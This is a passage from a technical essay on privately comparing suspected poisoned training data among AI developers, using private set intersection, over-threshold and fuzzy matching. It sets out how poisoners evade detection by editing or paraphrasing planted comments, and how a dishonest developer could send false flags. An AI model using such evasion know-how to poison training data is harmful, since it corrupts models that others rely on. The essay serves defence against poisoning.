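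D could use this to damage a rival's data. If *k* is 1, a list of 2<sup>20</sup> entries could flag every page of a newspaper archive or a programming forum that D believes A relies on. The same number of false flags scattered at random would achieve little, since they would cover only about 0.01% of a pool as large as the one behind *Olmo 3*, which has 9.7 billion documents. A holds the flagged pages and can read them to rule out gibberish, but not the attacks that Draganov and colleagues or Hu and colleagues studied, where the poison looks like ordinary text. A would have to either throw away good data or ignore a warning that might be real.

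Leaving entries out is even easier. D might omit poison that it found only after training a model on it, or pages from an archive that it doesn't want rivals to know it bought. A then gets no match, just as it would for a clean page. D could also fill its whole list with random strings, which never match anything, and still collect warnings from the other three. Padding hides how many real entries a list contains, so it would also hide that D's list has none.

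### Whether D can prove that a flag is true

Cryptographers can partly guard against false inputs by tying a flag to a fixed record, an outsider's approval or the result of a calculation, but none of these proves that the flagged page is poisoned.

#### Committing in advance

To make a commitment, D publishes a short string that fixes its list without revealing it, and the protocol then accepts only the matching list. The string has to include a random value, or rivals could test guesses against it as they can with plain hashes. The commitment stops D from quietly adding entries between runs, and an auditor could later ask D to reveal the list and explain a flag. It does not stop D from committing to a list that already contains false flags.

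Committing to the whole corpus gives more protection, because the protocol could then reject flags on documents that D does not hold. D could get around this by crawling the newspaper archive first. Each developer would also need a new commitment for every new crawl, and developers can't use a commitment to prove that it covers everything they train on.

#### Signatures from a third party

Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) propose a general method for restricting parties to inputs that a trusted authority has signed. It works for protocols based on linear secret sharing, the kind used in the flag count. Bartusek and colleagues do something similar for PSI, and suggest using it for content moderation in encrypted messaging and for watchlists in anonymous electronic cash. No authority exists that could decide what counts as poison the way one can decide what belongs on a watchlist.

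Common Crawl could sign a statement that a page had certain content on a certain date. This would stop D from inventing pages, but it wouldn't show that a real page is poisoned. To vouch for that, a signer would need a better detector than the ones that did badly on Poison Fountain. A signer with such a detector could run it for all four developers, who would then have much less reason to compare their lists.

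Signatures on individual entries don't prevent omissions either, because D can choose which signed entries to submit. To stop this, the authority would have to sign the complete list, and it would still know only about the entries D had shown it.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a false statement passes only with negligible probability. D could commit to its corpus and prove that every document on its list came from that corpus and scored above 0.9 on an agreed detector. It could also prove that it had listed every document in the corpus with such a score. This would be the best of the three remedies against omissions, although it wouldn't cover documents that D had kept out of the committed corpus.

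However, if A also has the detector, it doesn't need D's proof. A match means A holds the same text, so A can run the detector itself and get the same score.

D's flag is more useful to A when it is based on something A lacks, such as a private detector or odd behaviour in a model that D has trained. D could commit to a private detector and prove that it applied the same one to every document. A would then know that D had not singled out particular pages after committing, but not whether the detector is any good or whether D had biased it against a certain newspaper. If D traced a strange preference in its model back to a dataset, it could in principle prove that it did each calculation correctly. But running a large language model inside such a proof takes a lot of computation, and someone would still have to decide whether the preference came from an attack.

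#### Requiring a second flag

Setting *k* to 2 offers some protection against a single lying developer without relying on any of these tools, because a page then counts as suspicious only if two other developers have flagged it. Two developers who collude could still get a page wrongly marked as suspicious.

Requiring a second flag would cause the developers to miss more poison. Suppose A's corpus contains 250 poisoned comments, and each of the other three developers has a 4% chance of holding any given one, the rate for independent filters in the previous section. Even if every developer catches all the poison it holds, A would receive warnings about roughly 29 of the 250 with *k* at 1, and about one with *k* at 2. If the developers had identical crawls and filters, A would lose no warnings by requiring a second flag.

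## Exact matching with private set intersection and its cost

An exact match is the simplest poisoning signal to compute privately. Developer A wants to know which of its million candidates are on developer B's suspicion list. This problem is called private set intersection (PSI). Cryptographers could solve it before it had that name, and the oldest solution only requires raising numbers to powers.

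### Matching with two secret exponents

A and B agree on a public hash function that turns a document into a number. Each also picks a secret exponent. In a toy version, they do all arithmetic modulo 23, A's secret is 3, and B's is 7. A has a candidate page that hashes to 4. B's list contains the same page and another that hashes to 13.

1. A raises 4 to the power 3. The result is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and A sends the 18 to B.
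2. B raises 18 to the power 7 and sends back the remainder, 6.
3. B raises its own two entries to the power 7. The 4 becomes 8 and the 13 becomes 9. B sends both to A in random order.
4. A raises these to the power 3. The 8 becomes 6 and the 9 becomes 16.
5. A finds the 6 from step 2 among the results of step 4, so its candidate is on B's list.

This works because the order of the exponents makes no difference. Both orders give 4<sup>21</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 6. B's other page becomes 16, which matches nothing, and without B's exponent A can't recover that page from the 9 it received.

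With a modulus of 23, either side could try every exponent. Real protocols use far larger groups of numbers, or points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a feasible way to recover the exponent. B can't hash a guessed page and test it against what A sent without A's exponent. Unlike with keyed hashes, each side holds only half of the key, so neither can produce a comparable fingerprint alone.

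If B shuffles its replies in step 2, A learns how many of its candidates match but not which ones. This would be a quick first step for developers who don't know whether their corpora overlap enough to make sharing worthwhile. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) proposed something similar for organisations deciding whether to pool data about cyberattacks. With lists of 200 items, one organisation could measure its overlap with 99 others in about 54 seconds.

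Every item in both sets must be raised to both exponents, and exponentiation is slow compared with most computer arithmetic. Current protocols of this type take tens of seconds for two sets of 2<sup>20</sup> items, and the time grows roughly in proportion to set size. *DP-PSI* (2022) reports tests of an elliptic-curve version on sets of up to 2<sup>28</sup> items and describes it as practical up to 2<sup>27</sup> (about 134 million).

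### Oblivious pseudorandom functions

Faster protocols use an oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into a label that looks random to anyone without the key. In the oblivious version, B holds the key, and A gets the labels of its own inputs without learning the key or revealing the inputs or labels to B. To find matches, B sends A the labels of the items on B's list, and A compares them with its own labels.

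*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses a version with one more step than the toy example. After receiving the 6 from B, A removes its own exponent. Exponents in this group repeat every 11 steps, and 3 × 4 is one more than 11, so raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3. A raises 6 to the power 4 and gets 8. B gets the same number by calculating 4<sup>7</sup> from its own copy of the page, but A never sees the 7. Both sides then hash the 8 together with the page to get the final label. B can send the labels for its list once and reuse them for A's next batch.

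The newest protocols use ordinary hashing for almost all of their computation. The two-party protocol in *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from their multi-party work, needs at most 128 computationally intensive operations, however long the lists are. Each is an oblivious transfer, in which A holds two random keys and B receives one of them without A finding out which.

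Each transfer produces one bit of the label. A has two keys, each of which gives a random-looking bit for any page, and uses the first key's bit as the label bit. B has only one of the keys, so A sends B a compact table that records whether the two bits differ for each of A's candidate pages. If B has the first key, it already has the label bit and ignores the table. Otherwise, it looks up the page and flips its bit if the table indicates a difference. B then has A's label bit for any page that is among A's candidates. For any other page, the table returns a random answer, so some of B's bits are wrong in a way that A can't predict, and A can't recognise the label even if it later guesses the page. B can't tell from the table which pages A put into it.

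The fastest earlier protocols already matched two sets of 2<sup>20</sup> items in about one second, with tens of megabytes of traffic. The new protocol is about 1.5 times faster on a local network but only 3% faster at 10 megabits per second, where moving the data takes most of the time. Further gains from better cryptography will therefore be small for companies that are far apart. *Just-in-Time-OPRFs and a Modular Framework for Fast Private Set Intersection* (Bellare, Ranjan and Riepel, 2026) derives both main families of fast protocols from a single construction, which suggests that the field has settled on this approach.

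For two developers with a million fingerprints each, private exact matching takes about the same resources as sending a list in the clear, and both can run it many times a day.

### What three or more developers should compute

PSI for more than two parties normally returns only the items that all of them hold. This suits hospitals looking for patients who appear in every hospital's records, but it is the wrong function for finding poisoned data. If A submits a batch of candidates and B, C and D submit their suspicion lists, the protocol returns only the candidates that appear on all three lists.

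| A's candidate | Flagged by | Standard multi-party PSI | Over-threshold PSI, two flags needed | Pairwise PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | B, C and D | Found | Found | Found three times |
| Page 2 | B and C | Missed | Found | Found twice |
| Page 3 | B | Missed | Held back | Found once |
| Page 4 | Nobody | No match | No match | No match |

The standard function would miss almost all poisoned comments if the developers filter their data independently. With the 4% chance used earlier for each developer, all three others would hold a given poisoned comment about one time in 16,000. If each attack puts 250 comments into A's corpus, A could expect about one warning per 60 attacks. Adding a fifth developer would make this worse, because one more company would have to hold and flag the same comment. With the other two functions, a fifth developer could add warnings but not remove any.

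Much of the research nevertheless addresses the standard function. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that passes data around a ring of participants so that no participant carries most of the load. This cuts traffic by up to 74.8% compared with earlier protocols, but the leader at the end of the ring still learns only which items all participants have in common.

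The "threshold MPSI" that Ling and colleagues offer as an extension of their multi-party protocol differs from over-threshold PSI, despite the similar name. It reveals the items that all parties share, provided there are enough of them to meet the threshold, so it would also miss pages 2 and 3.

Their main protocol is still the best guide to how much time and communication protection against cheating requires. They report that it takes 8.8 seconds and 1,140 megabytes for ten parties with 2<sup>20</sup> items each, and is secure against malicious behavior by up to eight of the ten. An earlier protocol with malicious security took 203 seconds and 4,493 megabytes in the same test. For four parties, three of them corrupted, the new protocol takes 5.1 seconds and 446 megabytes. The version that assumes semi-honest parties takes 2.2 seconds and 231 megabytes, so malicious security would roughly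 double the time and communication for the four developers.

The test conditions were favourable, since all the parties ran on one laptop over a simulated local network. At 400 megabits per second with a realistic delay, the ten-party run took 42.8 seconds, and at 200 megabits it took 65.7 seconds. Each run gives the answer to only one party, so four developers would need four runs for all of them to get it.

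The measurements also cover only the online phase, which begins once the parties have their lists. Before that, the parties have to generate a large supply of linked random numbers. These don't depend on the lists, so they can be generated overnight, but doing so still takes computation. *Breaking Free* (2024), which computes the union of several private sets instead of the intersection, shows how long this preparation can take. With 2<sup>20</sup> items each, three parties needed 4.4 seconds online and 96 seconds in total, while five parties needed 7.0 seconds online and 373 in total. The ratio may be quite different for other protocols, but the online time alone is a poor guide to the total.

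### Pairwise matching

The four developers can avoid the problem of the standard function by running a two-party protocol for every pair. Each developer's batch has to be compared with the other three developers' lists, which makes 12 runs. At about a second each, the runs would take about 12 seconds even one after another, and they would use a few hundred megabytes of traffic in total. *Faster Than Ever* includes a version that is secure against malicious parties.

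The drawback is that A sees every flag and who raised it. A can count the flags and ignore pages with only one, but B can't keep a flag hidden from A until another developer flags the same page.

The number of pairs also grows quickly, from six among four developers to 1,225 among 50. Abadi and colleagues designed their deduplication protocol, EP-MPD, with this in mind. It arranges the clients in a tree. Neighbours compare their sets first, then groups of two compare with groups of two, and so on until one half of the clients compares with the other half. A helper server assists in one of two ways:

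- In the first variant, every pair of clients shares a key. Each client encrypts its items under all the keys it shares and sends the results to the helper, which looks for repeats. The helper learns how many items each pair has in common.
- In the second variant, the helper holds the key of an oblivious pseudorandom function. The clients get their labels from it and then compare labels directly with one another, so the helper learns only the size of each set.

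For 50 clients with 2<sup>19</sup> items each, the first variant took 1,160 seconds and the second took 7,653. For ten clients, they took 162 and 1,530 seconds. Abadi and colleagues also ran an existing two-party protocol on every pair of clients, which took 617 seconds for ten clients and 15,974 for 50. EP-MPD therefore appears to be at most about 14 times faster than pairwise matching, a figure that comes from the first variant with 50 clients.

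Most of that lead comes from comparing EP-MPD with a slow two-party protocol, which took about 13 seconds per pair. The fastest two-party protocols now need about a second for sets twice as large. At that speed, matching all 1,225 pairs among 50 developers would take about 20 minutes, roughly as long as EP-MPD's faster variant. The comparison is rough because the machines and programming languages differ, but there is still no sign that four developers, or even 50, need a special protocol to match in pairs.

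Three details of the EP-MPD experiment also affect how its numbers can be reused. First, Abadi and colleagues ran the clients one after another on one machine and then estimated the parallel running time. Second, their items were only 32 bits long. At that length, two unrelated sets of 2<sup>19</sup> random items would share about 64 values by accident, so real fingerprints have to be longer. Third, EP-MPD deletes a duplicate from one side as soon as it finds it, which is right for cleaning a training set but wrong for counting flags. If A, B and C all hold a page, A drops its copy after matching with B and never learns that C has it too.

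### Over-threshold matching

When the four developers require two flags, over-threshold PSI comes closest to the function they want. If A submits its candidates, A counts as one holder of each page, so a threshold of three means A plus two developers who flagged the page.

In the protocol of Arpaci and colleagues, each holder of an item turns it into one share of a secret, which can be reconstructed only from a threshold number of shares. Suppose the threshold is three. The participants share a key, which they keep from a central server called the aggregator. Each developer that holds a given page uses the key and the page to derive the same two random-looking coefficients, say 5 and 2. These define the curve 5*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup>, which has height 0 at *x* = 0. The first developer submits the curve's height at *x* = 1, which is 7, the second submits the height at *x* = 2, which is 18,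 and the third submits the height at *x* = 3, which is 33. The aggregator then calculates 3 × 7 − 3 × 18 + 33, which gives the height at *x* = 0 of the curve through the three points. The result is 0, so all three developers hold the same page. If the third had a different page and submitted 40, the result would be 7. Two heights alone reveal nothing, because a curve of this form can be drawn through any two such points.

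The aggregator needs to know which heights belong together. If each of four developers submitted a million unlabelled heights, it would have about 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> combinations to try. Labels would identify the matching heights, but would also reveal every overlap to the aggregator, including those below the threshold. Arpaci and colleagues instead have each participant put its heights into a table at positions that depend on the page and the key. The same page has the same position in everyone's table, and random numbers fill the gaps. If two of a participant's pages are assigned the same position, only one can be stored there, so each participant fills 20 tables with different arrangements, which reduces the chance of missing a match to below one in a trillion. The aggregator only has to compare heights at the same position across every possible group of three participants.

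They tested this on a week of network logs from 54 Canadian research and educational institutions, looking each hour for outside addresses that had contacted at least three of them. On average, 33 institutions took part, the largest set had 144,045 addresses, and the aggregator needed 170 seconds on a server with 80 processor cores. The slowest hour took 438 seconds, with 40 institutions and up to 220,011 addresses each. These times exclude the time each institution spends preparing its tables.

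Four developers form only four groups of three, compared with 9,880 for forty institutions. Although the developers' lists would be almost five times as long as the largest set in the slowest hour, by the same arithmetic the aggregator would finish in about one second. However, each developer would send around 500 megabytes of tables to represent a list that takes up 34 megabytes in plaintext.

The aggregator is the weak point because, like the neutral matching service for keyed hashes, it can test guesses if one developer gives it the key. Otherwise it learns less than that service, because matches below the threshold stay hidden. In a second version, separate key holders help compute the heights, and the aggregator can't test guesses on its own unless all of them collude with it. Preparing the tables takes about ten times as long in this version.

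Yang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection*, do without an aggregator. One participant, the leader, learns which of its own items reach the threshold and who else holds them. This fits A's situation well, since B, C and D learn nothing from A's run, although they may not want A to know who flagged a page. The paper offers two protocols, which it tests on a server with 80 virtual cores and a local network without limits:

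- The faster one took 24.8 seconds for five parties with 2<sup>18</sup> items each and a threshold of three. With ten parties and a threshold of five, it took 182 seconds. It withstands collusion by at most two fewer parties than the threshold, so with a threshold of three any two developers could break it.
- The stronger one withstands collusion by all but one of the parties. It took 208 seconds for five parties with 2<sup>16</sup> items each, and 903 seconds for ten. The paper gives no times for larger sets.

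Running time grew in proportion to set size for both protocols, so five parties with 2<sup>20</sup> items would need about 99 seconds with the faster protocol and 55 minutes with the stronger one. Even so, progress has been quick. The protocol that Yang and colleagues set out to improve needed more than nine hours for ten parties with 32 items each and a threshold of seven.

The most suitable function is therefore also the hardest to scale, but mainly when there are many participants and a high threshold. Twenty developers would form 184,756 groups with a threshold of ten, compared with 1,140 with a threshold of three. Developers have little reason to set a high threshold, because A can lose most of its warnings if even a second flag is required.

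Security is a bigger obstacle for rival developers. Both over-threshold papers prove their protocols secure only against semi-honest parties, and the multi-party protocol with malicious security doesn't compute the function the developers need. Of the options measured here, only pairwise matching gives them both useful answers and protection against cheating, but it reveals single flags.

### From a million fingerprints to ten billion

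The pool of web pages behind *Olmo 3* holds almost ten billion documents, far more than a suspicion list with a million entries. Ten billion documents would fill about 9,540 sets of 2<sup>20</sup>. If developers A and B split their documents into sets at random, they would have to compare every one of A's sets with every one of B's. They can avoid this by sorting documents into buckets by the first digits of their fingerprints. Identical documents then always land in the same bucket, so they only have to compare each of A's buckets with B's matching one. Bucket sizes vary by chance, but padding each bucket by about half a percent hides the differences.

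If the cost grows in proportion to the number of buckets, the multi-party figures for ten developers come to about 23 hours and 11 terabytes. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- It counts the online phase only. If preprocessing added as much as in *Breaking Free*, 23 hours would become three to seven weeks.
- It assumes a fast local network. At 400 megabits per second, the run would take almost five days.
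- It has one laptop work through the buckets in turn. A hundred machines could share them and finish about a hundred times sooner, if the network could keep up.
- It produces an answer for one developer, and only for documents that all ten hold.

The same calculation for the other protocols shows how much depends on the function and on whom the developers trust.

| Protocol | Sets of 2<sup>20</sup> | Ten billion documents |
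|---|---|---|
| Two-party PSI, one pair | About 1 second | Under 3 hours |
| Ling and colleagues, multi-party, 4 developers, malicious | 5.1 seconds | 14 hours |
| Ling and colleagues, multi-party, 10 developers, malicious | 8.8 seconds | 23 hours |
| Arpaci and colleagues, 4 developers, trusted aggregator, 80 cores | About 1 second (estimate) | Under 3 hours |
| Yang and colleagues, faster protocol, 5 developers, 80 cores | 99 seconds (estimate) | 11 days |
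| Yang and colleagues, stronger protocol, 5 developers, 80 cores | 55 minutes (estimate) | 1 year |

Published runs at this scale are rare. In *Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-Element Sets*, Kamara, Mohassel and colleagues (2013) wrote that the most efficient protocols could handle only a few thousand items, and they designed protocols for billions of items by adding an untrusted server. *A Plug-n-Play Framework for Scaling Private Set* describes a later two-party run on billion-item sets that kept its data on solid-state drives and took 34.2 hours, compared with 74 minutes for an insecure comparison of hashes.

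A billion items would probably take longer than the 16 minutes implied by today's speed of a second per million items. Comparing the plain hashes took 55 of those 74 minutes, and a private protocol has to do the same kind of comparison on labels. The fast modern figures also come from sets that fit in memory. Buckets help here as well, since each one is small enough to fit. The *Plug-n-Play* framework similarly spreads the work of any PSI protocol over many machines.

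### Lists against lists, and lists against a corpus

Knowing which documents all the developers hold would tell them little about poison. Only the comparison by web address needs whole corpora. It can expose cloaking, where a site serves different content to different crawlers. The developers could match addresses in one run, then addresses combined with content fingerprints in a second. An address that appears in the first result but not in the second had different content in their corpora. This would require matching the whole corpora twice, and each developer would learn a great deal about the others' crawls.

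For all other exact matches, at least one side needs to enter only its suspicion list. If both sides do this, matching takes seconds, but it can only confirm A's suspicions about pages it had already flagged. To be warned about other pages, A has to enter its candidates.

A new batch of a million candidates takes about three seconds to match against the lists of B, C and D in turn. For a corpus of ten billion, A would need 9,540 batches, which would take about eight hours on one machine and perhaps a terabyte of traffic. The other developers' lists are much smaller than A's corpus. Cryptographers have built protocols for sets of very unequal size, but these usually give the result to the side with the smaller set. B would then learn which of its flagged pages A had collected, and A would learn nothing.

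A can save more by entering fewer documents. Once it has checked its existing corpus, it only needs to enter new candidates, at least until the others add to their lists. *Updatable Private Set Intersection from Symmetric-Key Techniques* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives protocols for sets that keep changing, so the parties don't have to start over each time. A could also begin with the pages where strangers can most easily plant text. If 3.4% of A's pages have comment sections, the share that Graf and colleagues found, checking those pages against all three lists would take about 16 minutes.

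## Near matching for altered copies

Two developers can match a million fingerprints privately in about a second, but an attacker can defeat exact matching by changing one character in each copy. Suppose B has flagged a planted comment that reads "The new plane is quiet and always lands on time." A holds the same comment with an exclamation mark at the end. The two hashes differ, so PSI finds no match.

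The developers can handle this case before they run any protocol. They normalise their text by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, then hash it. Normalising doesn't help if the attacker changes "always" to "usually". For that, the developers need fingerprints that change only slightly when the text changes slightly.

### Fingerprints that survive small edits

Developers already use such fingerprints to remove near-duplicates from their own training data. They cut each text into short overlapping passages and compare the resulting sets. If each passage is a pair of neighbouring words, each version of the comment contains nine passages. The versions share seven of these and have 11 distinct passages between them. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct ones, is 7/11, or 0.64.

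MinHash estimates this similarity from a short list of numbers. For each number, a program hashes every pair in a text and keeps the smallest result. The two versions of the comment contain 11 different pairs, each equally likely to have the smallest hash. The versions keep the same number only if that pair is one of the seven they share, so the probability of a match is 7/11, or about 0.64. Alrashed and Orabona used 112 hash functions, which would give each version 112 numbers, of which about 71 would match.

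Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so Alrashed and Orabona divided the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight and compared two documents only if they agreed on at least one whole band. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) gives the probability of such a match as 1 − (1 − *s<sup>r</sup>*)<sup>*b*</sup>, where *s* is the similarity of the documents, *b* is the number of bands and *r* is how many numbers each band contains. With 14 bands of eight, the probability is 92% for documents with a similarity of 0.8, but only 32% for the two versions of the comment.

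SimHash produces a single string of, say, 64 bits. It hashes each passage and sets each bit of the string to the value most common at that position among the hashes. The two versions of the comment would differ in about 13 of the 64 bits, while unrelated texts differ in about 32. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that SimHash needs much less storage and computation than MinHash but is generally less accurate.

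Near matching can find far more than exact matching. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that 5.81% of 13,197 real chatbot prompts were exact duplicates, while MinHash with a threshold of 0.9 flagged 31.32%.

Planted comments are harder to match than whole pages because they are short. With passages of five words, a more typical length, the two versions of the comment have a similarity of 0.2, while the same edit in a 500-word page leaves a similarity of 0.98. Comparing whole pages would also miss a shared comment. If an attacker posts an identical 60-word comment under two different 500-word articles, the pages have a similarity of about 0.05. A and B would have to fingerprint each comment or paragraph separately, which multiplies the number of items.

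Differences in how developers process a page can also hide a match. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of old Polish texts, contains some works both as clean transcriptions and as machine-read scans. The two versions share so few passages that MinHash can't pair them. Two developers who convert the same web page with different tools would usually get much more similar texts, but they would still do better to agree on one tool for fingerprinting.

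### Matching by distance

Fuzzy PSI adds a measure of distance and a threshold to ordinary PSI. One party learns which items in the two sets are within the threshold of each other, and the protocol hides the rest. Most recent protocols treat each item as a point with several numerical coordinates. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the over-threshold protocols) first gives nearby points the same ID, then checks the exact distance. For example, if points match when they differ by at most 2 in each coordinate, A's point at (10, 40) matches B's point at (11, 39).

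1. B draws an interval around each coordinate of its point and gives each interval a random number. It assigns 5 to the interval from 9 to 13 and 8 to the interval from 37 to 41. The point's private label is the sum, 13.
2. A does the same. It assigns 3 to the interval from 8 to 12 and 6 to the interval from 38 to 42, so its label is 9.
3. Each party looks up its own point in the other's intervals. A's point falls inside both of B's, which gives 13, and B's falls inside both of A's, which gives 9. The results stay secret-shared, so neither party sees them.
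4. The parties add each point's own label to the number they looked up. Both totals are 22, and a pseudorandom function turns them into the same ID. A coordinate outside every interval would have produced a random number, and the IDs would have differed.
5. The parties privately check the exact distance between points with the same ID. If it is within the threshold, A receives B's point.

The final check is necessary because one party's overlapping intervals have to share a number, which can give a distant point the same ID. The protocol also needs every point to have at least one coordinate in which its interval overlaps no other interval in the same set. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "separate" assumption. Protocols with the milder "apart" assumption only need a minimum distance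 between a party's points, but the work they require doubles with each extra coordinate.

Suspicion lists are likely to break both assumptions. If B has caught 50 edited copies of the same comment, it has 50 points close together. B could keep one copy and drop the other 49, but A might hold a version that is close to a dropped copy and too far from the one B kept.

### A few coordinates or hundreds of bits

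The fastest protocols of 2026 handle hundreds of thousands of points. In the table, the results from Yang and colleagues and from *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) use the same distance as the example above. Both teams ran the two parties on one server with a simulated 10-gigabit connection. The last row comes from *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026), which measured distance by counting differing bits, used one processor core per party and simulated a one-gigabit connection.

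| Protocol | Items per side | Dimensions | Threshold | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, "apart" type | 262,144 | 2 | 16 | 20 s | 0.1 GB |
| Hao and colleagues, "apart" type | 262,144 | 8 | 16 | 380 s | 6.5 GB |
| Yang and colleagues | 65,536 | 4 | 16 | 17 s | 0.9 GB |
| Yang and colleagues | 65,536 | 16 | 32 | 50 s | 5.5 GB |
| Hao and colleagues, strictest spacing | 262,144 | 64 | 16 | 110 s | 6.8 GB |
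| Hao and colleagues, strictest spacing | 262,144 | 64 | 1,024 | 245 s | 13.1 GB |
| Rausch and colleagues, no spacing assumption | 4,096 | 511 bits | 31 | 267 s | 10.8 GB |

Zhang and colleagues report that their protocols are up to 43.7 times faster than earlier ones. They also found that a protocol published in 2025 reuses a random mask in a way that leaks the sender's data, so reported speedups in this field deserve some caution.

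The 64-dimensional results don't carry over to 64-bit text fingerprints, because the protocols require that the intervals around a party's points never overlap in any coordinate. Points can meet this requirement when their coordinates are large numbers, such as positions on a map. But a bit can only be 0 or 1, so the intervals around any two fingerprints overlap in every coordinate. Protocols designed for bit strings have a similar problem. For one that needs spacing between strings, Rausch and colleagues calculated that, with 512 bits and a threshold of 128, no set of more than three strings could meet the spacing requirement. MinHash numbers don't fit these protocols either, because when two of them differ, they differ by a random amount.

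Short fingerprints also do a poor job of separating altered copies from unrelated texts, whichever protocol compares them. Suppose A and B each hold a million 64-bit SimHash fingerprints. A threshold of 13 bits would catch just over half of edits like the one from "always" to "usually". But if unrelated texts have random fingerprints, it would also produce about a million accidental matches, an average of one per candidate. A threshold of three bits would produce almost no accidental matches but would catch fewer than one in 2,000 of these edits. Longer fingerprints work much better, so short texts need hundreds of bits.

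### Finding people who register twice

Rausch and colleagues built xDup for humanitarian organisations that want to find people registered for aid with more than one of them. Many recipients have no reliable identity number, and staff spell names differently or guess dates of birth. The records could also cause harm if they leaked. Some organisations currently exchange hashes of the records, which fails for the same reasons as it would for AI developers.

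In xDup, each local team cuts the names, date of birth and other details in a record into two-character pieces. It turns the pieces into a string of 511 bits, each based on a different MinHash value. Two records with similarity *s* differ in each bit with probability (1 − *s*)/2. Rausch and colleagues count records as a possible match if they differ in at most 132 bits, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.48. By the same formula, the two versions of the planted comment would differ in about 93 bits and count as a possible match, while unrelated texts would differ in about 255.

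The team then secret-shares each string between two computers, called compute nodes, which the headquarters of two different organisations run. The nodes compare every new record with every existing one:

1. Each node combines its share of the new record with its share of the old one. The two results differ in exactly as many bits as the original records do.
2. For each bit, the second node picks a random mask. Through oblivious transfer, the first node receives the mask if their bits agree, or the mask plus one if they differ. The second node doesn't find out which.
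3. Each node adds up its numbers. The difference between the totals is the number of differing bits, but neither node sees both totals.
4. Another oblivious transfer compares the difference with 132. Each node gets a share of the yes-or-no answer, and only the team that submitted the new record can combine the shares.

A committee of people from the organisations then examines each possible match.

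For ethical reasons, Rausch and colleagues tested the system on altered entries from North Carolina's voter register instead of real aid records. Each duplicate had up to four changes, such as swapped letters or a birthday replaced with 1 January. In a search of 131,072 records, xDup missed 0.57% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098% of the people who had no duplicate. At about the same false-match rate, 255-bit strings missed 2.2% of duplicates and 127-bit strings missed 10.9%.

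Checking 2,048 new records against 131,072 existing ones takes an estimated 179 minutes and 456 gibibytes of traffic between the nodes. An earlier MPC system would need more than ten days for the same check. Checking a single new record takes about ten seconds, fast enough to do while the person is still at the desk.

### What carries over to web text

The bit strings would work for text, and the protocol needs no spacing between them, so B could enter all 50 edited copies. The two-node setup would also suit developers who would rather trust a pair of outside organisations than each other. But xDup compares every pair of records. Matching A's million candidates against B's million-entry list takes 4,096 times as many comparisons as the humanitarian example. At the same speed, it would require about 17 months and two petabytes of traffic. The simpler version, in which A and B run the protocol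 directly, would take about 190 days on one core per side. They could divide the work among many machines, but a 10-gigabit connection would still need almost a week to carry the data.

*FOLD* (2026) notes that comparing all pairs of documents in a large corpus takes too much computation even without cryptography, and proposes a search that compares each document only with likely matches. Private protocols can't use such shortcuts unchanged, because the choice of which items to compare can reveal something about them.

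Perhaps for this reason, the closest systems for text still find only exact matches. *Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes duplicates from the private text of several clients who are training a model together. A key server helps the clients turn their documents into tags, and a second server looks for equal tags. The paper says the exact method can be replaced with an existing fuzzy one to find near matches. That would be harder than a simple substitution, because the second server can look up equal tags in a table but not similar ones.

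A and B can avoid this problem by hashing each MinHash band and entering the results into an ordinary exact-matching protocol. Two documents then match if any of their bands do. With 14 bands per document, a million documents become 14 million entries, which would take about 15 seconds at the speed of current two-party PSI. Using 100 bands would take less than two minutes. Splitting each page into ten paragraphs would make either run take ten times as long.

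This approach loses some accuracy. On Rausch and colleagues' registration data, it found 86.5% of duplicates with 100 bands per record and 76.1% with 30, while xDup found 99.4% at a similar rate of false matches. For AI developers, finishing in minutes instead of months is worth losing an eighth of the matches. With this approach, they could also use an exact-matching protocol that withstands malicious parties. Yang and colleagues say it is unclear how to add that protection to their fuzzy protocol without making it much slower, and xDup relies on two nodes that follow the protocol and don't collude.

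The accuracy figures may not apply to poisoned training data. Rausch and colleagues assume that most errors in the records are accidental, and they say their method is inappropriate if people can lie about their details without being caught. A poisoner alters copies on purpose and can keep altering them until they no longer match.

### An attacker who rewrites every copy

Even light editing can prevent a near match. Replacing four well-spaced tokens in a 100-token passage reduces its similarity to the original, measured on runs of five tokens, to 0.66. This is below the 0.8 threshold that Alrashed and Orabona use.

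The edited copies can still influence a model. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers put ten copies of a passage in a model's training data, then tested whether they could detect from the model that it had been trained on the passage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.90 with identical copies and 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each. With about a third of the tokens replaced, they scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. The experiment measured memorisation, not backdoors or shifted opinions, but it suggests that an attacker loses little influence by varying the wording.

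Passage-based fingerprints cannot detect a full paraphrase. "You can count on the latest aircraft to arrive punctually, and the cabin is peaceful" makes the same claim as the original comment but shares no pair of neighbouring words with it. *DecomposeRL* (2026) reports that MinHash failed to identify paraphrased claims even at a threshold of 0.7. To catch them, it used an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

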